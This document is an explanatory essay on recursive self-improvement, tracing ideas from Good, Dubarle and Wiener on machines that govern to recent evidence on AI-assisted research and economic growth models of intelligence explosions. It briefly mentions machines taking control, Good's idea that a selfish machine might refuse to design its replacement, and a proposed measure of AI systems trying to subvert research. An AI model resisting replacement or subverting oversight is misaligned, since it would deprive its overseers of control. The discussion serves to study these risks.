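# Self-Improving AI, Rapid Economic Growth and Whether Machines Should Govern

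## Where the two questions came from

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones. Two questions about such machines date from the early years of electronic computing. One is how fast the process would run, and whether science and the economy would speed up along with it. The other is whether machines that capable would end up governing, either because people chose to give them power or because people got used to following their advice. Both questions appear in a short 1962 essay by the British statistician I. J. Good.

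Good came to the subject through code-breaking. He had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and, as Barrat recounts in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, supplied much of the theory behind Colossus, one of the first electronic computers. The computers of the early 1960s could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good thought the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, but one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a few per cent more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

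At that point, Good wrote, science would develop explosively, which a footnote defines as far faster than any science had ever moved before. This definition compares progress with the past and does not require it to approach infinity. Medicine would make giant strides every month. Good gave no figures for economic growth. He brought the economy into the essay by discussing robots, which the main machines would design and which would put people out of work.

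In Good's account, the machines would cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation. They would then need to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for these problems. To succeed, the suggestions had to be sensible and come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". The second condition reads as a joke, but it separates the quality of advice from people's reasons for following it, since people may follow bad advice because it is impressively presented.

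Good also wanted there to be eventually only one such oracle, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together". Good saw this as a possible route to world government. It depends heavily on his assumption that the machines would choose to merge. It also leaves that decision to the machines, although Good had put them under the United Nations one paragraph earlier.

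Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he doubted it, and one of the book's editors added a note that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time. Good also thought that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by getting bigger.

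The essay is less famous than the paper that followed it, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

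As Barrat points out, people who quote the passage often leave out Good's proviso. The proviso is odd because the builders would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself.

None of this was entirely new in 1965. Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) reports that Turing concluded in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a report for IBM, described the intelligence explosion and said it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled matters. Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) suggested an association to deal with the dangers and proposed peace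 through computerised cooperation between countries. Good later became pessimistic. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, he suspected that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### The governing machine

The worry about machines that govern is older than Good's essay and did not depend on self-improvement. On 28 December 1948 the French newspaper *Le Monde* published "Towards the governing machine", an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic. Dubarle was reviewing *Cybernetics*, published about two months earlier, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. As Triclot (2010) notes in *La machine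 à gouverner*, almost nothing that would now count as a computer existed at the time, so Dubarle was extrapolating from anti-aircraft predictors, plans for chess programs and machines for office work.

In the text that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted in *Règne machinal* (2021), Dubarle's machine would collect information on production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population, and work out how the situation would probably develop under each measure open to the government. Dubarle then borrowed from game theory, the mathematics of choosing well when the result also depends on what others choose. He compared government to a game with many players and incomplete rules. A state with the machine would be the best-informed player in every part of the game and the only one coordinating all the moves. It could make anyone else choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation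 with the plan simply by playing well, without any outside violence.

Dubarle also saw why it might not work. In human affairs the rules change as people react to the results, sometimes very quickly. He cited the Gallup organisation, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. As far as he could judge, only two things could make the predictions stable. Either most people would have to remain unaware of what was going on while informed players took advantage of them, or they would have to be willing to leave the decisions to one or a few privileged players. Both conditions depend on the people being governed, so more computing power would not supply either.

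Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He replied that the danger was that some people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that politicians would adopt techniques so indifferent to human possibility that a machine might as well have devised them. He did not fear the machine itself as a ruler, because it was far too crude to show even a thousandth of a human being's purposeful independence.

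This reply relied partly on the crudeness of the computers of the time, and that part has weakened as computers have improved. The rest does not depend on how capable the machine is. Wiener complained that his countrymen had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", the ability to settle what their purposes should be. He said they would accept a machine's decisions because the decisions were skilful, without asking what principles lay behind them. He added that a machine able to learn would not necessarily decide as people would have, or even in a way they could accept.

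Fourteen years later, in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener offered a motive for this kind of deference. People facing a dangerous decision like to shift the responsibility to chance, to their superiors, or to a device they cannot fully understand but which has "a presumed objectivity". This is close to Good's status-acquiring box, but Good thought the box would help sensible advice get a hearing, while Wiener thought such a device would help people avoid answering for what they did.

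Dubarle himself soon saw the matter as less urgent. By 1950, Triclot reports, he was telling readers of the magazine *Esprit* that the means for an effective scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

### How a modern AI model works

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is close to what engineers now build. A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train a language model, developers feed it text and have it predict the next fragment of a word. A program measures how far off the prediction was and nudges every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these nudges, the weights encode a good deal about language and the world people write about.

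A second stage, post-training, adapts the model to particular uses. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers increasingly use post-training to make models more capable, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*.

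After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed while it runs. It produces its answer one fragment at a time, and each fragment takes some computation. An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task is finished or something stops it. An agent can search documents and write, test and repair programs. Since AI research consists largely of writing and testing programs, agents are the most direct way AI takes part in making AI.

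All of this uses compute, the computing power used to train AI systems, run them or test ideas about them. Compute is usually measured in arithmetic operations. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises an estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025.

A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by using the same compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If one training method needs 10^25 operations to produce a model, and a new method needs half as many to produce an equally good one, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Good's loop could therefore run partly in software, with AI systems finding better ways to train their successors on existing computers.

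### Growth rates and elasticities

Whether such a loop "explodes" depends on the kind of growth it produces. Linear growth adds the same amount every year. A stock of 100 machines that gains 10 a year grows by 10% in the first year, but by only 5% a year once there are 200 of them. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. A quantity growing at a fraction g a year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is 35 years at 2% a year, an ordinary rate for a rich country, and 2.6 years at 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" economic growth. Over the 35 years in which 2% growth doubles an economy, 30% growth would multiply it almost ten thousand times. Neither is accelerating in the sense that matters here, because both percentage rates stay constant.

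In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes 8 years, the next 4, then 2, then 1 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 16 years. Growth that reaches infinity on a definite date like this is called singular. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a model of singular growth must break down before that date. Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. If the doublings take 8 years, then 8/2, then 8/3, then 8/4 and so on, each is quicker than the last, but the total time they take increases without limit.

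An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. If a farm that hires 1% more labour harvests 0.5% more grain, the elasticity of the harvest with respect to labour is 0.5. The effect compounds over large changes, so with a constant elasticity e, doubling the input multiplies the output by 2 to the power e. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the labour raises the harvest by only about 41%.

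Elasticity also distinguishes the kinds of growth. Here it measures how the speed of improvement responds to the level already reached. With an elasticity of zero, the speed never changes and growth is linear. An elasticity of one gives exponential growth, and any constant elasticity above one gives singular growth. Much of the dispute over intelligence explosions is about the size of numbers like this one.

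This is harder to apply to AI because capability, unlike economic output and compute, doesn't come in units that can be added up and doubled. The research group Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. That change in the index is real, but Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no available scale guarantees that one more point always means the same amount of improvement, so the shape of a curve may partly reflect the scale used. Algorithmic efficiency avoids part of this problem because it counts the operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

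### Three claims in one essay

Good went from a machine that designs machines to world government in about two pages. He relied on three claims, any one of which could be false even if the other two were true.

One claim is that AI progress would accelerate once AI systems did AI research. This could be false even if the systems were brilliant, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Another claim is that economic growth would accelerate too. Faster AI progress may not cause this if output also depends on things that better software cannot quickly supply, such as power stations or the time a clinical trial takes. And cheap, capable machines might raise growth a good deal even if they had stopped improving.

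The remaining claim is that the resulting machines could, or should, be trusted with authority. Growth rates and capability test scores cannot settle this, because it depends partly on whose purposes the machines serve and on what gives anyone the right to rule. The claim also differs from the prediction that people will obey such machines. People might obey them long before anyone has shown that they deserve it, especially if the machines are impressive enough.

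## What counts as recursive self-improvement, and how much of it exists

People disagree about whether AI progress will accelerate and whether recursive self-improvement has already begun. Much of the second disagreement is about what the term means. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines four narrower notions instead, because writers used the term so inconsistently.

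The weakest notion of recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop, in which a system's output today becomes its input tomorrow. Most technologies have such loops, and AI has had them for a long time. A stronger notion is that AI research could be automated, meaning that AI alone could make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. This concerns only ability, so a laboratory might reach that point and still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. A still stronger notion is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. The strongest is singular growth in capability. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for this case, which is a stricter usage than Good's.

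The four run from weak to strong, but AI development need not pass through them in order. Full automation might bring no acceleration if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough, a possibility that Good passed over in 1965 when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Acceleration could also come before full automation, because the definition requires only that the number of human researchers stay fixed, not that it be zero. A laboratory with a constant staff could progress faster each year while people still made the main decisions. The speed-up could also stop, because the feedback might weaken.

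### One term, several meanings

According to METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, everyone agrees that recursive self-improvement involves feedback in which models' capabilities help make better models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, use the term for any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, also an AI researcher, uses it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. They write that this has not happened yet.

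About a month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used the same term for AI helping to speed up AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing. A reader of both could conclude that recursive self-improvement was under way in May but had not yet started in June, even if Anthropic's systems had not changed.

In October 2026, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement, because its Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini. The same week, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) stated that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Both statements can be true, because Gemini can help create its successor without significantly speeding up the research process as a whole.

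Sceptics often accept the inclusive version too. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) grants that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. At a July 2025 expert workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, participants disagreed about what the existing tools meant. Some observers took them as evidence that full automation was coming, and others as a mundane extension of the software researchers had always used.

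The inclusive sense is closer to ordinary speech and describes something that is plainly happening, but it covers both a feedback loop that speeds up research by 1% and one that makes it ten times faster. Full automation is a clearer milestone, though a laboratory might speed up greatly before reaching it, or reach it without speeding up. For forecasting AI progress, the strength of the feedback matters more than which definition is used.

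### Three hard cases

Chip-design programs help engineers lay out faster chips, and then run faster on those chips. The electronics industry has had this feedback loop for decades. If the programs contain no AI, the loop isn't recursive self-improvement even in the inclusive sense, because no AI system has helped to make a more capable AI system.

The case is different when the AI system that designs the chips also benefits from them. Google has used AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, to design hardware, schedule work across its data centres and train models. According to Playtech.ro's Romanian-language article *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*, AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of code used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so this is a feedback loop, but the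 gain is small. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, a 1% saving equals a little over three days of progress at that rate. AlphaEvolve has made other improvements, but it would take a great many of this size to change the overall pace.

An agent that rewrites only the program around a fixed model is harder to classify. The program controls what input the model gets, which tools it can use and how it checks its work, so a better program can make the agent more capable without changing the model's weights. If the improved agent is then better at rewriting the program, this is recursive self-improvement in the inclusive sense, but not in Favaro and Clark's sense, because nobody has built a successor to the model.

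Cunningham and colleagues work out what happens when AI can improve only one of two necessary parts of a process. If the total compute is the sum of what the two parts use, overall efficiency A satisfies 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the parts. Suppose running the model takes half the compute for a task and wasteful steps in the surrounding program take the other half. Removing all the waste would double efficiency. An agent might therefore improve itself quickly for a while and then stall, unless it also found a way to improve the model.

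The last case, a laboratory where AI writes most of the code but people choose the experiments, already exists. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, while people still chose the goals. This arrangement counts as recursive self-improvement under the inclusive definition but not under Anthropic's. The division of labour alone doesn't determine whether it could produce self-sustaining acceleration.

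Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, suggests treating self-improvement as a property of the whole research system, including its people, computers and review procedures. Burtsev uses "operational closure" for the fraction of a potential research gain that gets through this system and into the next model. Closure can be high in a laboratory with many people, if they check and adopt AI-generated work efficiently, and low in a highly autonomous one, if most of its output fails evaluation. In Burtsev's model, the loop amplifies itself if the boost that each improvement gives to later research outweighs the growing difficulty of improving further. Rapid progress alone is weak evidence of such a loop, because a company can get it by buying more compute. The loop may also start too slowly for anyone to notice.

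### How much faster people work with AI

In the first half of 2025, METR tested how AI tools affect programming speed. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, had them list 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. In an update on this work, METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

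METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and gathered data on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new recruits took 4% less, but the intervals around both estimates include zero (from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits).

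By then, though, many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so METR thinks its estimates are too low. It believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

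Neither experiment was about AI research, and maintaining a mature open-source project is different work from testing a new training method. The early trial also used tools that are now well out of date. Its most lasting finding may be that the developers were wrong about even the direction of the effect.

Surveys cover more people and are easier to repeat, but they rely on this same kind of judgement. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how long their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times as long. It also asked, in three ways, how much AI changed the value of what they produced, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

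The gap arises because researchers use AI for some work they would not otherwise have done. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly have needed one. METR therefore regards value as the better guide to research progress, although it is harder to estimate.

The value figures are also open to doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value measures. METR could inspect the work in two of these cases, and was confident that the respondents had overstated their gains. The trend may be more reliable than the level. Respondents answered the same question for different dates, and the median estimate was a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times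 for March 2026, with 2.5 times expected for March 2027.

In an exploratory analysis of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent, METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks. Records of such sessions avoid some problems of relying on people's memory, but they can overstate the overall speedup because they leave out everything people did without AI. For example, if AI makes half of someone's work ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the records show a tenfold gain, but the person finishes everything only 1.8 times faster.

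The highest well-known figure comes from Anthropic, which polled 130 employees on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as without AI. The real gain is probably smaller, and Anthropic expects so too, because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count time saved on tasks they took up only because AI had made them easy. The March question tried to prevent this by asking about the kinds of projects staff would have worked on anyway, but people answering a poll on the office chat system may not separate those from the work they took up because of AI.

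### Can models do the research itself?

Writing code faster helps research only if a person or an AI chooses good experiments. Anthropic routinely tests this more directly by giving new Claude models a program that trains a small AI model and asking them to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speed-ups of real training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting program was. The goal and the measure of success were also fixed in advance.

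In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents devised every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

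To test models' judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unproductive path. It showed various models only what had happened before the wrong turn and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better next step. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

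Cunningham and colleagues cite this as Mythos Preview beating humans 64% of the time, but they leave out that Anthropic chose these moments because the person had made a poor decision. On 127 other moments, when the person's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is still informative because they all faced the same situations, although with 129 moments, chance alone could move each score by about eight percentage points. The test supports the claim that models are getting better at catching researchers' mistakes, but it doesn't establish that a laboratory would do better by letting models choose its experiments.

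### Why more activity need not mean faster progress

In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A long program can do the same job as a short one, and some of the new code does work that nobody would have bothered with before. In April Claude made over 800 fixes that sharply reduced one class of errors, a job that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't necessarily move Anthropic's research four years ahead. The extra code has also made human review a bottleneck.

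When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still have been small at the end. The increase suggests that researchers found the company's coding agents useful. But compute is an input to research, and if discoveries did not increase to match, the same figure would be evidence of falling returns.

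OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although available compute had also grown a lot. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with these measures.

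Making researchers four times as productive might not quadruple total research effort, because AI research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, and show that an input's share of spending equals its elasticity in a company that spends efficiently. If the elasticity for labour is one third, quadrupling researchers' output with the same compute multiplies total research effort by 4 to the power 1/3, or about 1.6. This assumes that the elasticity stays the same over a very large change. The gain would be smaller if experiments are hard to replace with more thinking. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that even a true fourfold gain in staff productivity would not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

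*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises, in Russian, an October report in which Google DeepMind looked at results as well as activity. The report drew on questions to 12 senior staff and an internal index built from 92 tests. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. Agents handled 11.9% of code changes without human involvement in September, up from 7.5% in April. People remained central to choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing failed training runs.

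The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with either a modest speed-up or none. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and compute.

In late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind its faster model development and better performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Google had released further models since Argon, so the effect may have grown. He may also have been using the term in its inclusive sense. Still, an executive's explanation to a newspaper is weaker evidence than the measurements in the October report.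 Neither source is disinterested, since a company may want to sound reassuring in a safety report and impressive in an interview.

Better measurement would have to separate how much of the work AI does from what difference this makes. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Some track the extent of automation, such as how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes on capital instead of labour. Others track the consequences, including how often AI-made errors escape human review and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. They also want companies to compare safety research with work on capabilities, because AI could speed up one much more than the other. No single measure would be enough. Benchmarks, for example, mostly test software engineering, so they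 are a poor guide to how well AI chooses research ideas or how hard it is to fit AI into a working laboratory.

To measure the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues would most like laboratories to publish the growth of their algorithmic efficiency, their spending on each research input, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They would also like a randomised trial of how much more researchers achieve with a slightly better model. Most surveys instead compare working with AI to working without it. That comparison could show a large gain even if each later model adds little, and a loop accelerates only if each new model adds enough to the pace of research.

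*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both reporting measures of staff productivity and of how they used AI in development. None of these measures covered how well staff understood the work AI did for them, and neither company had proposed a level of automation at which it would impose limits.

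## The argument for an intelligence explosion

When Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion, he left most of his assumptions unstated. There are four:

1. AI systems will become at least as good as people at designing AI systems.
2. A better designer will design a successor that is a better designer still.
3. The gains will not shrink too fast from one system to the next.
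4. Nothing will intervene, such as a war, a ban or a decision not to build the successor.

The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, in each case "absent defeaters" such as a natural disaster or a lack of motivation to continue. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step, so his conclusion could be true even if progress were too slow for Good to have called it an explosion.

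Chalmers relied on what he called the proportionality thesis to get from AI+ to AI++: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose intelligence can be measured on a scale where percentages are meaningful, and each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The hundredth successor is then nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, no successor gets more than about 21% above the original. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the gains shrink and how fast.

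Chalmers thought that denying the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries and expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on that thesis.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, focuses on growth. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was several orders of magnitude above ours. Growth can look unstoppable for decades and then level off. World population rose so quickly in the 20th century that a 1960 model had it reaching infinity in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would flatten out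 at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad considers accelerating growth over such a range improbable to begin with, so he wants correspondingly strong evidence for it. He also expects ideas to get harder to find. American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more people and money into it. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

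His two further reasons for doubt are bottlenecks and physical limits. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.

His remaining objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose roughly in a straight line. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. The evidence from chess is weaker than it looks, though, because every 400 extra rating points multiply the odds of winning by about ten, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in the odds. The objection therefore depends a good deal on the choice of scale, although that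 doesn't explain away the results for weather prediction.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers's evidence is more convincing. Chalmers defended proportionality by arguing that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, and that the difference in ability may not have been small. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since someone could be more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing machines.

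This last point is a weaker objection to the loop itself, which needs only design ability. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, a narrow skill at improving algorithms is enough for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency, even if AI's broader abilities lag behind. The resulting AI would fall short of Good's ultraintelligent machine, at least at first.

Thorstad makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that the speed of improvement equals the design effort applied ("optimization power") divided by the resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom suggested that resistance might stay low because, for example, engineers who had copied a human brain into software could soon find ways to simplify it, and a system could learn from a much bigger library. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue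 long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) reply in *Rebooting the singularity* by distinguishing a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and almost as worrying for AI safety. This is a reasonable concession to Thorstad. A burst of progress that stopped after a hundredfold gain would be consistent with his paper, and could still be too fast for anyone to check whether the new systems were safe.

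They also defend the strong version with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. These respond more directly to the claim that ideas get harder to find, which defenders of an explosion generally accept. Thorstad has good evidence that research productivity falls. But if better AI also means more AI researchers, progress can speed up while each researcher achieves less, provided their numbers grow fast enough to compensate.

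### The condition for acceleration

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next two doublings of efficiency take 6 and then 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and then 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would reach infinity after 8 months if the pattern continued. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

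Economists write the same idea as an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress in the same time. Researchers usually get in each other's way or discover the same things, so λ is normally below 1. At 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%.

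The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is zero, a team of constant size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is above zero, a fixed number of human researchers makes ever slower progress in percentage terms. With a β of 0.5, for example, their growth rate falls by about 29% each time efficiency doubles. Jones argued that technology had still kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown too.

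AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that many recent models share. Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the compute C devoted to it multiplied by how efficiently AI uses that compute, so L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With compute fixed, this rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β. That is the central condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If λ equals β, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows down.

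Ord uses the letter r for the number that determines whether an intelligence explosion occurs, and so do Eth and Davidson, but they define it differently. Ord's r is the exponent 1+λ−β. Eth and Davidson's r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, which corresponds to the ratio λ/β, the returns to research. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ widely at other values. For example, when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, Ord's r is 1.4 and Eth and Davidson's is 3.

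### How fast is an explosion?

A loop can pass the threshold and still accelerate slowly. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β is 0.5, the next doubling takes 11.2 months, the one after that takes 10.4, and the whole infinite series takes about 15 years. If β is 0.75, the next doubling takes 13.3 months and progress keeps slowing.

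Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take seven and a half years if β is 0.5 and almost seventeen if it is 0.75. But early on, the two cases would be hard to tell apart. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. That interval is several times wider than the gap between 11.2 and 13.3 months.

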